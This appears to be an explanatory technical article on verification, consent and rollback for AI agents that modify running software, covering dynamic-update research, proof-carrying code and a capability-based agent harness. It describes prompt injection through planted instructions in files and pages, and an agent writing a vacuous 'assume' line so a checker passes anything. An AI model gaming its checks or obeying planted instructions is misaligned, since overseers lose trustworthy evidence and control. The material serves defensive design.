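# Safety conditions for AI systems permitted to modify other running software

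## What it means to change software while it is running

A live update changes a program's code or data while the program keeps running. Engineers have worked on this technique, called dynamic software updating, for more than forty years, mainly for systems that cannot conveniently stop, such as telephone switches and file servers. Live patching applies it to a kernel, the core of an operating system, usually to fix a security flaw. A person used to write each update and decide when to apply it. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, now do some of the writing and some of the deciding. They repair apps that people are using, adjust the settings of cloud services, and rewrite the instructions that they or other agents follow.

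The safety conditions for an AI system that modifies running software are the guarantees that should hold before one of its changes takes effect. They concern verification (evidence that the change is right), consent (agreement from someone entitled to give it) and rollback (a way to undo the change if it turns out badly). What each has to guarantee depends on what can go wrong when software changes while it is running, which is easiest to see in programs without AI.

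### The parts of a live update

*Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, 2012) explains the mechanism with a thermostat that people control over a network. The thermostat's program repeatedly accepts a connection and handles a request to set or read the target temperature, which it keeps in memory in degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose a new version works in Celsius. To install it without stopping the program, the developer needs new code, a state transformer and an update point.

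The new code is an updated version of the function (a named block of code that other parts of the program can call) that handles requests. The compiler has routed every call to that function through a pointer, which stores the address of the current version, so the update only has to load the new code and change the address.

A state transformer converts the old version's data into the form the new version expects. Here it is one line that subtracts 32 from the stored number and divides by 1.8, so a target of 68 becomes 20. If the developer forgot it, the new code would report a target of 68 °C. Even the correct transformer can surprise someone whose client sets 68 just before the update and reads back 20 just after it. Some conversions also require judgement. Hayden, Smith and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, describe a record that gains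 a priority field. The transformer copies the old fields across, but the developer has to pick a priority for records that never had one.

An update point is a moment in a program's execution when a live update may take effect. In Ginseng, the research system that Hayden and colleagues used, the program calls a small routine at each update point. If an update is waiting and passes the safety check the developer has chosen, the system applies it. Otherwise the program continues to the next update point.

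In many of these systems, a function that is already running finishes in its old version, and only later calls use the new one. A change to a server's main loop would therefore never take effect, because the loop never ends and nothing calls the function containing it again. Developers get round this by moving the body of the loop into its own function, which the loop calls on every pass, but they have to do this before they deploy the program.

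### Restarts and staged rollouts

Most updates avoid these problems because an operator stops the old version before starting the new one, so old code never calls new code. But stopping the program loses whatever it held in memory, including caches, open connections and half-finished computations. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) puts the time to rebuild these at seconds to minutes. A service that has to stay available in the meantime needs spare copies.

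Operators who can run spare copies of a program can do a rolling upgrade. They start copies of the new version, send new connections to them, and shut down each old copy once it is idle. Hayden considers this good enough for web applications that have short connections and keep their data in an outside database. It works badly for other servers. A remote-login session or an audio stream can last indefinitely, and the user stays on the old copy, with its old bugs, until it ends. Memcached, which holds large amounts of data in memory, might lose that data, while Redis, a similar server, would have to reload it from disk.

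In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a small share of the machines first and extends it to the rest only if those machines stay healthy. This limits how many machines a bad change can reach, and it works for both restarts and live updates. But it doesn't protect the first machines, and an error that depends on exactly when a machine switches to the new code may well not appear in a small sample.

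### Two correct versions and a wrong count

A short web server program from Hayden and colleagues shows how such an error arises. On each pass through its loop, the server reads a packet from the network and calls `parse` to interpret the request. `parse` calls `escape` to process the raw text. If the request is for a file, the server then calls `get_file`, which logs the value of `cnt`, a variable that counts requests.

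The new version differs in two places. `escape` now takes two arguments (the values a caller passes to a function) instead of one, and the new `parse` passes two. The line that adds one to `cnt` has moved from `parse` to `get_file`, just before the log entry. Both versions produce the same log when started fresh and sent a request for a file.

Suppose the old version has handled 41 requests when a request for a file comes in. The log should show 42, but the number it shows depends on when the update is applied.

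| Moment of the update | Code that handles the request | Number in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the loop, before the server reads the packet | New `parse`, new `escape`, new `get_file` | 42 |
| Start of `parse` | Old `parse`, new `escape`, new `get_file` | 43, if the server gets that far |
| Between `parse` and `get_file` | Old `parse`, old `escape`, new `get_file` | 43 |

If the update happens between the calls to `parse` and `get_file`, the old `parse` has already raised the count to 42. The server then calls the new `get_file`, which raises it again. Every later entry is also one too high because nothing corrects the variable.

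An update at the start of `parse` is worse, because the old `parse` keeps running and calls the new `escape` with one argument instead of two. In C, `escape` would typically use whatever value was already where the second argument belongs. If the server kept running after that, it would also count the request twice, because the old `parse` still contains its own counting line.

Switching to the new code is safe at the top of the loop, because the new code then handles the entire next request and the loop itself is the same in both versions.

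The best-known automatic safeguard, activeness safety, catches only one of the two errors. It lets a system replace a function only when no thread, or strand of execution, is in the middle of executing it. It blocks the update at the start of `parse`, because `parse` has changed and is running. It permits the update between `parse` and `get_file`, because the only function running then is the one with the loop, which has not changed. Checking that every call has the right arguments is not enough either. In Hayden's variant of the thermostat, the new connection-accepting function sets up memory that the new request-handling function reads. If the update happens between the two, the memory has not been set up when it is read, and the program crashes even though every call has the right arguments.

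Updating at the top of the loop works because the server has finished one request and not begun another. This is close to what engineers call quiescence, in which the part to be changed is idle and nothing else is waiting on it. Hayden and colleagues compared three timing rules by applying real updates to three real servers, and only updating at this point caused no failures.

### What AI agents now change

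Production systems, the ones real users depend on, are the most familiar target. *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026) announced an agent for Replit, a company whose customers build and host apps with AI. When something breaks, the agent reads the app's production logs, looks for the cause, writes and validates a fix, and deploys it. The app's owner decides whether fixes are deployed automatically.

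Other agents mostly change settings. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* documents an agent that looks after services on the company's Azure cloud. The agent can restart a service, resize a machine or modify a configuration, and it then checks whether the fix worked. Microsoft has blocked it from running delete commands. Cognition's Devin Oncall investigates faults and can apply remedies such as withdrawing a recent release or adding capacity. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that it handles thousands of production alerts a day, and that at one customer it dealt with half of all incidents from start to finish on its own.

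Few of these changes patch a process in memory. A restart or a fresh deployment replaces the process, so it is not strictly a live update. But the service as a whole stays in use, with sessions open and other programs relying on it, so timing still matters. A restart in the middle of a database conversion can do damage that the same restart would not have done after the conversion had finished.

Agents also change their own harness. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution, excluding what the model itself has learned. In practice, this is the code that runs the model's tool calls, keeps its memory and enforces its permissions. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method that lets a model rewrite its harness's prompts, tools, memory and execution policies. Only the interface through which tasks arrive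 stays fixed, so that one version can replace another. DeepSeek has gone further in a developer preview by making every part of the harness a plugin and letting users test new plugins in memory. Shah (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, found that changing one module at a time and checking each change worked better than rewriting the whole harness.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish changing the program an agent is building from changing the agent itself. A bad bug fix harms one app, while a bad rule about when to stop checking one's work can affect every task that passes through the harness. Success at the first is also poor evidence of success at the second, because an agent can fix a bug correctly and still draw the wrong general lesson from it.

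The third target is other agents. *Agents That Improve Over Time* (QCon AI, 2026), a conference talk abstract, describes the Agent Optimizer in Microsoft's Foundry service. The optimizer treats an agent's instructions, tools and skills as settings, searches through variations, and scores them on a test, so that agents keep improving after launch. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes how to train one model to write patches for the harness of a second agent, whose own model stays frozen. The training procedure installs each valid patch, has the second agent run its tasks again, and rewards the first model according to the result. The tasks start over each time, so none is in progress when a patch is installed. An agent patched during a task would be in the same position as the web server, because it might have made its plan with the old tools and have to carry it out with the new ones.

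### Three separate questions

The double count happened because the switch came at a bad moment, even though both versions were good. Changing running software raises three separate questions: whether the new version is good, whether the switch is safe at this moment, and whether this party may make the change at all. If a buggy release arrives at the top of the loop, the switch is safe but the new program is still bad. An agent could also write a faultless fix and apply it at a safe moment without being allowed to change the system, for example because the owner had frozen all changes that week.

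Zhou and colleagues distinguish proposing a change, validating it, authorizing it and deciding how widely it applies, and they remark that products "often conflate" these decisions. They also give a formula for a gate, a check outside the proposer's control that decides whether a change takes effect or persists. The formula covers the validation evidence, the origin and authority of the proposal, and the scope of the change, but has no term for the moment the change takes effect. They address that moment separately when discussing agents with replaceable plugins, noting that tasks in progress must stay tied to compatible versions.

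Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes approval, which determines whether the Azure agent must ask before it acts, from permission, which determines whether it can access the resource. The agent needs both. In the sample request, the agent reports that an app is slow, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Clicking "Approve" authorizes the restart, but it is weak evidence that the timing is safe, because the request doesn't include what the app's users are doing at that moment.

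### Verification, consent and rollback

Verification guards against a change that is wrong. A verification guarantee is evidence, obtained before the change takes effect, that some stated property will hold afterwards. It has to cover the switch as well as the new version. The web server's developers could run every test on both the old and new versions without finding the double count. To catch it, they would have to apply the update in the middle of a test and repeat this for the different update points, as Hayden and colleagues did. The evidence can range from a handful of tests to a mathematical proof. A modest form is the non-regression test, which checks that a change has not worsened behaviour that worked before. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) includes one in a gate for an agent's revisions to its own operating instructions. Before a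 revision can persist, the gate checks the instructions against cases from earlier evaluations.

Consent guards against changes that the people responsible for a system would have refused, even if those changes are technically correct. Under a consent guarantee, no change takes effect until someone with authority over the software has agreed to it, and the agent cannot give that agreement itself. The agreement may cover a single action or a whole class of them. A Replit customer who switches on automatic publishing consents to fixes that nobody has written yet, which is much weaker consent than reading one fix and accepting it. Permission is the technical counterpart of consent. Some systems enforce it with capability tokens, unforgeable values that a program must hold to perform a given kind of action, such as writing to one directory. A token proves that the agent can act, but not that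 anyone wanted the particular action.

Rollback guards against errors that got past verification and consent. It means restoring the earlier state as well as the old code. If the web server's operator returns to the old version by a second live update, `cnt` stays one too high, because the error is now in the data. The thermostat needs a reverse transformer that multiplies the current target by 1.8 and adds 32, since someone may have set a new target after the update. If the original transformer discarded information, it can't be reversed, and the operator needs a copy of the state from before the update. Shi and colleagues require that removing a component reverse every change it made to its shared surroundings. For agents, Zhou and colleagues say a rollback must also restore the indexes and saved configurations that were derived from an update.

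Rollback cannot undo some effects, such as a sent email or a payment that the recipient has already spent. The only remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund, that offsets the effect. Shi and colleagues warn that when an agent edits its own harness, a faulty edit can disable the process that recovery depends on. The rollback code and the copy it restores from must therefore be kept where the agent cannot edit them.

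## What can be proved about a live update to an ordinary program

Proving that a live update is correct requires a definition of "correct". For the web server that counts its requests, a programmer could require that the log show 42. That requirement applies only to that server, and researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted a definition that would fit any program.

### Keeping the old behaviour

In *Dynamic Module Replacement in a Distributed Programming System* (1983), Bloom studied modules that run continuously and keep long-term data, such as the parts of a mail system. She wanted to make replacing a module invisible to the people and programs that use it. Running the new module beside the old one would not achieve this, because each would handle only some of the requests and neither would hold a complete record. She concluded that programmers can correctly replace a running module in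 far fewer situations than researchers had assumed.

In *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990), Kramer and Magee looked for rules that would work without knowledge of the data inside each component. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) describes Kramer and Magee's criterion as requiring the updated program to preserve all the observable behaviour of the old one.

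Under the quiescence rule, a component can be updated only when it is not taking part in an exchange and will not start one, and when no other component has started, or will start, an exchange that needs it. An idle component does not always meet these conditions. A payment service may have nothing to do while a shop waits for a customer to confirm a purchase, but the shop will need the service as soon as the customer answers. So the system has to hold back new exchanges and let the current ones finish before it makes the update.

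Whether a component is quiescent depends on where one exchange ends and the next begins. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a client program that gets a token from an authentication service and passes it to a server. The server then has the authentication service verify the token. A new version of the service uses stronger encryption and can't verify tokens that the old version issued. If the update happens after the client has its token but before the server verifies it, the system deadlocks.

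The authentication service is idle at that moment and has no data to convert, so a state transformer cannot cause an error. The problem is that the client still holds an old token. An engineer who treats issuing and verifying a token as two exchanges would judge the service quiescent and install the update, while one who treats them as a single exchange would wait. An and colleagues propose a monitor that watches recent calls and permits the switch only when no token is waiting for verification.

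In 1993 Bloom and Day objected that requiring an update to preserve all behaviour is too strict, because bug fixes and new features change behaviour on purpose. Before version 1.3.8, the data server Redis kept a set in the database after it had lost its last element. From 1.3.8 on, Redis removes the empty set, so Kramer and Magee's criterion would forbid that update even though the change is small.

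### Reaching a state of the new version

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, proposed a condition on the program's state, meaning everything in its memory at one moment, including its place in the code. Bierman, Hicks and colleagues (2003), in *Formalizing Dynamic Software Updating*, set out the definition:

- A running program is a pair (P, s), where P is the code and s is the state.
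- An update supplies new code P′ and a state transformer S. Applying it turns the pair into (P′, S(s)).
- A state is reachable for P′ if P′, started fresh, could arrive at it for some series of inputs.
- The update is valid if the program, continuing from S(s), eventually enters a reachable state.

Cazzola and Jalili (2016), in *Dodging Unsafe Update Points in Java Dynamic Software Updating Systems*, explain the idea by comparison with a restart. The updated program should eventually be in a state it could have entered if the operator had stopped the old version and started the new one. The Celsius thermostat passes this test because it stores a target of 20 after the update, and a fresh copy would do the same if someone set that target. Bug fixes and new features can also pass, because the standard is now what the new version can do.

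Gupta and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every update, whether the update is valid. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. For any program, one can construct an update that is valid exactly when that program finishes, so a procedure that could always decide validity could also decide halting.

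One such construction starts with any program Q. The new version has a variable, `mode`, which is 0 at every fresh start. While `mode` is 0, the program waits in a loop and never changes the variable. The state transformer sets `mode` to 1, which makes the new version run Q. If Q finishes, the program clears its memory, sets `mode` back to 0 and enters the waiting loop.

While Q is running, `mode` is 1. After a fresh start, `mode` is never 1, so none of these states is reachable. If Q finishes, the program enters the waiting loop, which is reachable. The update is therefore valid if and only if Q finishes.

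This rules out a procedure that correctly decides whether each possible update is valid. Someone can still prove that a particular update is valid, and a tool can recognise some valid updates and reject everything else. Gupta and colleagues also gave conditions for recognising some valid updates. Bierman and colleagues report that the resulting analysis covered only C code without functions, stack memory or heap memory, and that it could handle a reorganised version of the same algorithm but no change in what the program does.

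Makris and Bazzi conclude in *Immediate Multi-Threaded Dynamic Software Updates Using Stack Reconstruction* that developers have to help choose the update points and write the state transformers. Their system, UpStare, generates a default transformer that copies the old data across, but the developer must confirm that the result is right. With some manual adjustment, they used it to update PostgreSQL, a database system of more than 200,000 lines.

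### Good updates that fail and bad updates that pass

Even a perfect test for reachability would wrongly reject some updates. Version 1.1.2 of the file server Vsftpd added a limit on connections from a single host. Suppose the limit is five, and one host has eight connections open when the operator applies the update. Users would expect the server to keep those connections open, but a fresh copy of the new version would never have accepted all eight. If they stay open indefinitely, the server never enters a reachable state, and the update counts as invalid.

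An update that cut off every connection would count as valid, because a fresh copy also starts with no connections. Hayden and colleagues point out that an operator willing to drop the connections could have restarted the server instead.

Bierman and colleagues give another harmless update that fails. A server's new version adds a time to each log entry, and the state transformer marks the older entries as having no time. The new version would never create such entries, and they stay in the log, so the server never enters a state that the new version could have reached on its own.

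Reachability can also miss plain mistakes, because it only requires that some history leads to the state, even if this program's history was different. If the thermostat's developer forgets the state transformer, the new version starts with a target of 68 °C. Unless the program refuses such settings, the update is still valid, because a client could have chosen that target on a fresh copy. The web server's double count passes too. Once the request is over, the server's memory holds 43 after 42 requests, as would a fresh copy that had handled 43 file requests.

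### Con-freeness and type safety

Other researchers set a narrower goal, type safety, which a computer can check. A type describes the form of a piece of data, such as the fields in a record or the arguments a function expects. Type safety means that code never uses a value in a form the value doesn't have.

*Mutatis Mutandis*, by Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, introduced a condition called con-freeness to protect type safety during an update. An update is con-free at a given moment if the old code still to run will make no "concrete" use of any type or function whose form the update changes, meaning a use that depends on that form.

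Suppose a function is about to read the second field of a record when an update reduces the record to one field. The update includes a new version of the function that reads only the remaining field, so the new program is consistent. But the old version is still running and will try to read a field that no longer exists, so the update is not con-free at that moment. It would be con-free after the old version had read the field, or if the old version only passed the record along without reading its fields.

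When an update arrives, a system can check whether it is safe to apply by examining the running program's code, stack and memory. But if the check fails, the operator may not know whether to try again in a second or give up. Stoyle and colleagues therefore analyse the program in advance and attach to each update point a list of types that an update may not change there. The developer can then see before release whether the program has enough usable update points.

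Researchers proved that con-freeness guarantees type safety in their model of a single-threaded program, and built a compiler that applies the method to C. They used it to update OpenSSH's server, vsftpd and the Zebra routing program, each through more than three years of releases. Over 27 releases of OpenSSH, they counted 2,673 changes to function bodies and 195 to function types. A system that refused all type changes would therefore have handled most of the individual changes, but it couldn't have kept the program updated from release to release.

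Type safety still guarantees much less than correctness. In the web server, con-freeness blocks the update at the start of `parse`, where the arguments would not match. The update between `parse` and `get_file` causes the double count, but con-freeness permits it because every function the main loop calls still takes the same arguments and `cnt` is an integer throughout.

Cazzola and Jalili describe a Java program that crashes for the same reason as the thermostat whose memory had not been set up, and again the types are correct. The new version's reading method needs a file object that only the new version of an earlier method creates.

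Makris and Bazzi list a stronger guarantee, transaction safety, which would prevent both errors. The developer marks a stretch of code as a transaction, and the system ensures that it runs entirely in the old version or entirely in the new one. If the developer marked the handling of a request as a transaction, the web server could update only before or after it. But the developer has to know which steps belong together, and transaction safety doesn't protect against a faulty state transformer.

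### Specifications from the client's side

Hayden and colleagues argue that the earlier definitions failed because they were meant to cover every program, and instead ask programmers to state what their own server's clients should be able to rely on. A client-oriented specification looks like a small client program that makes requests and checks the replies. An ordinary test might store the value 100 under the key 7 and then look it up, whereas a specification leaves the key and value open so it covers every possible choice.

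One of their examples concerns a key-value store, a server that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. In simplified form, the specification is:

```
k = any integer
v = any integer
set(k, v)
repeat any number of times:
    get any key, or set any key other than k
(found, result) = get(k)
assert found and result == v
```

The last line must hold no matter when the update happens, even during one of the calls to `set` or `get`. This specification is backward-compatible, meaning that both versions satisfy it and it should stay true across the update.

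Other updates need different specifications. If the new version adds a `delete` operation, the specification must use `delete` only after the update. The line `assume(updated)` ensures this by making the checker ignore every run in which the update has not yet happened. Some updates change the form of requests. For example, when the database Cassandra began grouping its keys into namespaces, `get` and `set` needed a namespace as an extra argument. A specification for that change uses the old form of the call before the update and the new form, with a default namespace, afterwards.

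Programmers can often generate these specifications mechanically from ones they have already written for a single version, and can write their own for unusual cases. For vsftpd, the programmer would state whether the update should preserve all, some or none of the existing connections.

### Merging the old and new programs

Ordinary checking tools analyse a single program, whereas a live update turns one program into another partway through. Hayden and colleagues solved this by combining both versions and the state transformer into one ordinary program. The merged program contains both copies of each function and a variable that records whether the update has happened. In simplified form, it replaces the old version's calls to `set`, and its update points, with these routines:

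```
call_set(k, v):
    if updated:  new_set(k, v)
    else:        old_set(k, v)

update_point():
    if not updated:
        updated = true or false
        if updated:  run the state transformer
```

The line that sets `updated` can assign either true or false, so at each update point the checker has to consider one run in which the update happens and another in which it doesn't. Functions already running finish in their old version, as they do in the real system.

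Suppose the old key-value store adds each new pair to the front of a list. If the key already has a value, the old pair stays further back, where `get` never reaches it. The new version saves memory by keeping only one pair for each key, so the state transformer has to delete the older pairs. One run of the merged program stores `v` under `k`, updates immediately, and looks up `k` with the new `get`. Another run updates only after several more requests. If the transformer deletes the pair containing `v`, the assertion fails in both runs.

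Hayden and colleagues proved that an update is correct, meaning that no assertion ever fails, if and only if the merged program is correct. Every run of the real update has a matching run in the merged program, so checking the merged program doesn't miss errors. Every run of the merged program also corresponds to a real one, so the check doesn't report errors that could never occur.

The theorem requires the new version to keep every function of the old one, but a programmer can represent a deleted function with a stand-in that fails when called. The C implementation treats a type change as a deletion and an addition, so it also catches old code that uses a value in its old form.

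The method extends to several updates in a row by merging the result with the next version. It could also check a rollback done through a second live update, as a change from old to new and back.

### Tests on Redis and smaller programs

Hayden and colleagues tried the method with two existing tools, Otter and Thor. Otter is a symbolic executor, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and explores the branches it could take. It is relatively easy to use but doesn't cover everything. Thor attempts a full proof, which gives more assurance but takes more time and manual work.

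"Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates" describes tests on several updates for two small programs, a key-value store and a server that holds a collection of numbers. It also covers six updates for Redis, one for each step from version 1.3.6 to 1.3.12. Redis had about 12,000 lines of C, and four of its updates needed state transformers, which convert the old version's data for use by the new one. Otter, a symbolic executor, could check every specification, usually in less than a minute. Thor, a verification tool, proved several properties of the small programs but could not handle Redis.

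Thor found an accidental error in one of the researchers' state transformers that could have crashed the program while it was deleting duplicates. For Redis, the researchers deliberately left out the transformer or put a simple mistake in it, and Otter detected the problem every time.

Checking an update took about four times as long as checking one version, as these examples show:

| Property and update | Tool | Old version (seconds) | New version (seconds) | Merged program (seconds) |
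|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored value can be read back, Redis 1.3.6 to 1.3.7 | Otter | 9.8 | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| A stored value can be read back, Redis 1.3.10 to 1.3.11 | Otter | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50.7 |
| The intersection of two sorted sets is correct, Redis 1.3.11 to 1.3.12 | Otter | 60.3 | 59.7 | 294.1 |
| A number stays in the collection, update that removes duplicates | Thor | 90.1 | 121.3 | 1,003.2 |

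Most of the extra time comes from checking the different points at which the update could happen. A run reached 3.7 update points on average, and at each one Otter had to explore the effects of updating there, including the state transformer's work.

The Redis results are weaker than a proof. To keep the search manageable, Hayden and colleagues replaced "any number of operations" with a single operation from a short list of relevant commands, so the check could miss an error that appears only after two such operations. Thor had no such limit on the small programs. It proved that the transformer for the collection of numbers kept every member, but couldn't prove that the transformer left only one copy of each.

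The method also doesn't check the server's main loop or network code, because the specification replaces the main function and calls `get` and `set` directly. It handles only single-threaded programs. Because the check starts from freshly initialised data, it doesn't cover a server whose data was already wrong before the update.

### A proof that the gate can check

No procedure can decide for every update whether it is good, so a gate can't be guaranteed to accept all the good updates and reject all the bad ones. It can require a proof with each update and reject any update without one. This will reject some good updates, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the gate only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones.

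George Necula introduced this arrangement in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The computer that will run a program sets a safety rule, and the program's author supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the rule. A small, trusted checker then checks the proof against the code. The author doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a false proof fails the check. This suits a gate for AI agents well, since an agent can write both the update and the proof.

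In *Dynamic Software Updating*, Hicks, Moore and Nettles used a technique closely related to proof-carrying code for live updates to a web server called FlashEd. Each update carried annotations that let a checker confirm it was type-safe and would not, for example, jump to arbitrary places in memory. The first large update had sixteen files and took 17.7 seconds to check and link. The second had fourteen files and took 18.3 seconds. Making the server updateable slowed it by 2% to 6%.

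The researchers put FlashEd on the public internet in October 2000 and tried never to shut it down. The checker caught updates that they had generated from the wrong version of a file, but missed a mistake in the first large update, which failed to set a flag properly. They had tested that update on a separate server, but still had to install a correction a week later. The proof still held, because it covered only type safety, which the flag did not affect.

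They also found a bug in the checker, which examined only some of the code in each file. The checker belonged to the trusted part of the system, which live updates could not change, so fixing the bug required shutting the server down. This restriction is inconvenient, but the checker would be a weak safeguard if an agent could replace it with a live update.

The same approach could cover what a server's clients rely on, by requiring a proof that no assertion in the merged program can fail. The gate should then do the merging itself, because the agent could leave out an update point at which its change would fail. The gate must also install exactly the code and state transformer that the proof covers.

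### Has AI made these proofs cheap?

Bierman and colleagues wrote in 2003 that it was extremely difficult in practice to prove things about large programs or to write precise specifications for a system before and after an update. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematical theorems.

A gate could benefit from this kind of progress. Thor failed on some of the small programs because it could not reason well enough about pointers, arithmetic and collections together, and Hayden and colleagues knew of no tool that could. An AI system can try many approaches to such a proof and discard the ones that fail. The checker protects the server from a bad proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

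But AI's success in proving theorems does not show how much work it would take to verify an update to Redis. A theorem usually has a short statement that mathematicians already agree on, while a proof about a server needs an accurate description of how its programming language, operating system and update mechanism behave. The proof may also need repair each time the code changes, and an agent trying to end an outage can't wait long for it. AI weakens the old objection that proofs take too much effort to write, but the time and work needed to verify everyday updates remain uncertain.

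### When the specification is wrong

Faster proofs don't help if the specification is wrong or incomplete. In the key-value store, suppose the state transformer keeps the oldest value for each key instead of the newest. A client stores 1 under the key 7, replaces it with 2, and reads back 1 after the update. The specification above would not catch this because it starts with an empty store, sets `k` once, and then allows changes only to other keys, so `k` never has an older value for the transformer to choose. The update could be proved to meet that specification and still lose data. Hayden and colleagues also used a specification that sets the same key twice and requires the second value to be returned, which would expose the mistake.

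An update can also pass because its specification checks nothing. The `assume` line makes the checker ignore runs in which a condition is false. If an agent writes an assumption that can never be true, the checker ignores every run and finds no failures, whatever the update does. An agent that proposes an update should therefore not have final approval over the update's specification.

Writing a specification involves some decisions that are not technical, such as whether vsftpd should keep the eight connections that exceed its new limit. If an agent makes that choice in the specification, a proof will show only that the update carries it out. The server's operator has to approve the choice, and may find a short specification easier to judge than the code.

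A gate can test for weak specifications by damaging the update on purpose, as Hayden and colleagues did with Redis. If the specification still passes when the gate removes the state transformer, the proof provides no evidence that the transformer is right. This test would expose the weak specification in the key-value store, because without the transformer the old values stay at the back of the list, `get` still finds the newest one first, and the specification passes. The test is only a partial safeguard, because a specification that fails when the transformer is missing may still pass when the transformer has a subtler fault.

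## What can be proved about agents that extend their own software

Hayden and colleagues' proofs about live updates each needed a specification written for that update. An agent that extends its own harness may write tools that nobody planned, so no such specification exists for them. Researchers working on these agents have mostly proved things that don't depend on what the new code is for: limits on what an addition can touch, conditions for removing it cleanly, and conditions for changing an agent's plan partway through a task.

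### Permissions in L3M

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness from Amazon for agents that write their own tools. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so their theorems are about the code that runs. The harness no longer compiles if someone changes it in a way that breaks one of these proofs.

An attacker may plant instructions in any of the web pages, files or messages that an agent reads. Eisenach and colleagues assume that the attack has already worked and that the model requests whatever the attacker wants. The harness must then keep those requests within the agent's existing permissions.

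These permissions come from a grant, a record of what an agent may do, such as which directories it may write to and which internet hosts it may contact. A person writes the grant for the first agent, and no agent can change its own grant. When an agent starts, the harness creates one capability token for each permission in the grant. The file token contains the list of directories, and the network token the list of hosts.

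Every function that affects the outside world takes a token as an argument. In simplified form, a tool fetches a web page with a call like this:

```
fetch(network_token, request)
```

A tool without a network token can't make this call, because it has nothing to pass as the first argument. A tool with a token can contact only the hosts on that token's list. The harness checks the address against the list before it sends the request, and the code that talks to the operating system checks it again. The harness offers the model only the tools that the agent's tokens cover.

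Suppose an agent reads in a repository file that it is allowed to push changes to the main branch. The agent may act on this, but the push will fail if its access token doesn't permit pushing to that branch, because text the model reads cannot change the token's permissions.

All of this depends on tokens being impossible to forge. Only the module that defines a kind of token can construct tokens of that kind. A checker runs at every build and rejects code that constructs a token anywhere else, or that reaches the operating system from outside a short list of trusted modules. It examines the code after Lean has expanded it, so renaming a forbidden function doesn't hide it. The build process provides this protection, and Eisenach and colleagues have not proved it as a theorem.

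### Child agents

An agent can start child agents to do part of its work. It asks the harness for a child with a particular grant, and the harness compares the request with the parent's own grant. If the request exceeds the parent's grant in any respect, the harness refuses it instead of trimming it. For example, a parent that can write to two directories and contact one host could start a child that can write to one of those directories and contact no hosts, but not one that can contact a second host.

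The parent also lends the child part of its budget, which the harness counts in model calls. For one round of loans, Eisenach and colleagues proved that the children's limits plus the parent's remaining budget never exceed the parent's original limit. They haven't extended the proof to later loans and repayments.

Even a child of the first agent can have authority that the first agent's grant doesn't include, so the obvious theorem, that no descendant has more authority than that grant, is false. Each agent has its own branches in Git, the version-control system that L3M uses for storage, and a child may receive access to its parent's branches. The parent's stored grant doesn't list them, so the child's grant contains something that the parent's does not.

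A descendant's authority provably stays within the first agent's grant, plus the branches and mail permissions that belong to each of its ancestors. This guarantee no longer applies once a person gives a wider grant to an agent partway down the tree. An agent can also end up with more authority than its parent, because its grandparent can later issue it a new grant, which the harness checks only against the grandparent's own grant.

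### From a file to a tool

Suppose an agent has to find every comment marked TODO in a large project. If it opens the files one at a time, each of them costs a call to the model. It can instead write a short Lean program that does the search and save it in its own directory. The next time the agent starts, the harness puts the program through three checks before offering it as a tool:

- **The seal.** The file must consist of a single expression in a restricted form. The harness checks the form first, because Lean can run code while it is still processing a source file, and rejecting the file afterwards would be too late. The harness then looks at what the program uses. It rejects unsafe code, attempts to construct a token, and new axioms, including the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.
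- **The type.** The program must declare which kinds of effect it uses, such as reading files or contacting the network. There are eleven to choose from. Lean compares the code with the declaration, so a program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
- **The surface.** The harness confirms that programs may use the declared effects and that the agent's tokens cover them.

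The TODO program declares only that it reads files, so a person can tell from the declaration that it won't change or send anything, without reading the rest of the code. When it runs, it receives tokens the agent already has. It can't call the model or open a shell, which would let it run other programs. It can start child agents, but only if their grants pass the same check.

A program and a child agent can together protect an agent from hostile input. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports has to act on pages that anyone can write. Instead of reading a page itself, it can call a program that gives the page to a child with an empty grant and asks whether the report describes a particular fault. The program converts the child's answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and returns only that word. A hostile page can still make the child answer wrongly, but it can't pass an instruction to the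 agent that acts.

In L3M, a new tool becomes available only when the agent restarts, which largely avoids the problem of choosing an update point. The harness rebuilds the agent's conversation from a permanent log, so a restart doesn't erase it. But the agent may still be halfway through a task, with a plan it made before the tool existed.

### What the theorems rest on

Each L3M theorem covers one check, and each relies on something outside the proof:

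| Theorem | What it relies on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts | The harness performing the check on every request for a child | Wider grants that a person issues later |
| A program that passes the seal directly uses only approved functions and constants | Lean processing the source correctly, and the approved functions behaving as intended | Whether loading a malicious file could affect the computer |
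| After an undo, a file has the contents it had before the agent's edit | Git returning the same bytes that the harness stored | Anything that has left the computer, and saved copies that Git has since deleted |

The undo theorem refers to copies that the harness makes before each edit by a file tool. The theorem includes its assumption about Git, so readers can see what could make the guarantee fail.

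Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about what a tool call can do, but not about whether the model should have made it. They acknowledge that they have no theorem about the safety of a whole session, and they argue informally that the separate checks together make the system safe. They also stress that nothing in their work guarantees a patch is correct.

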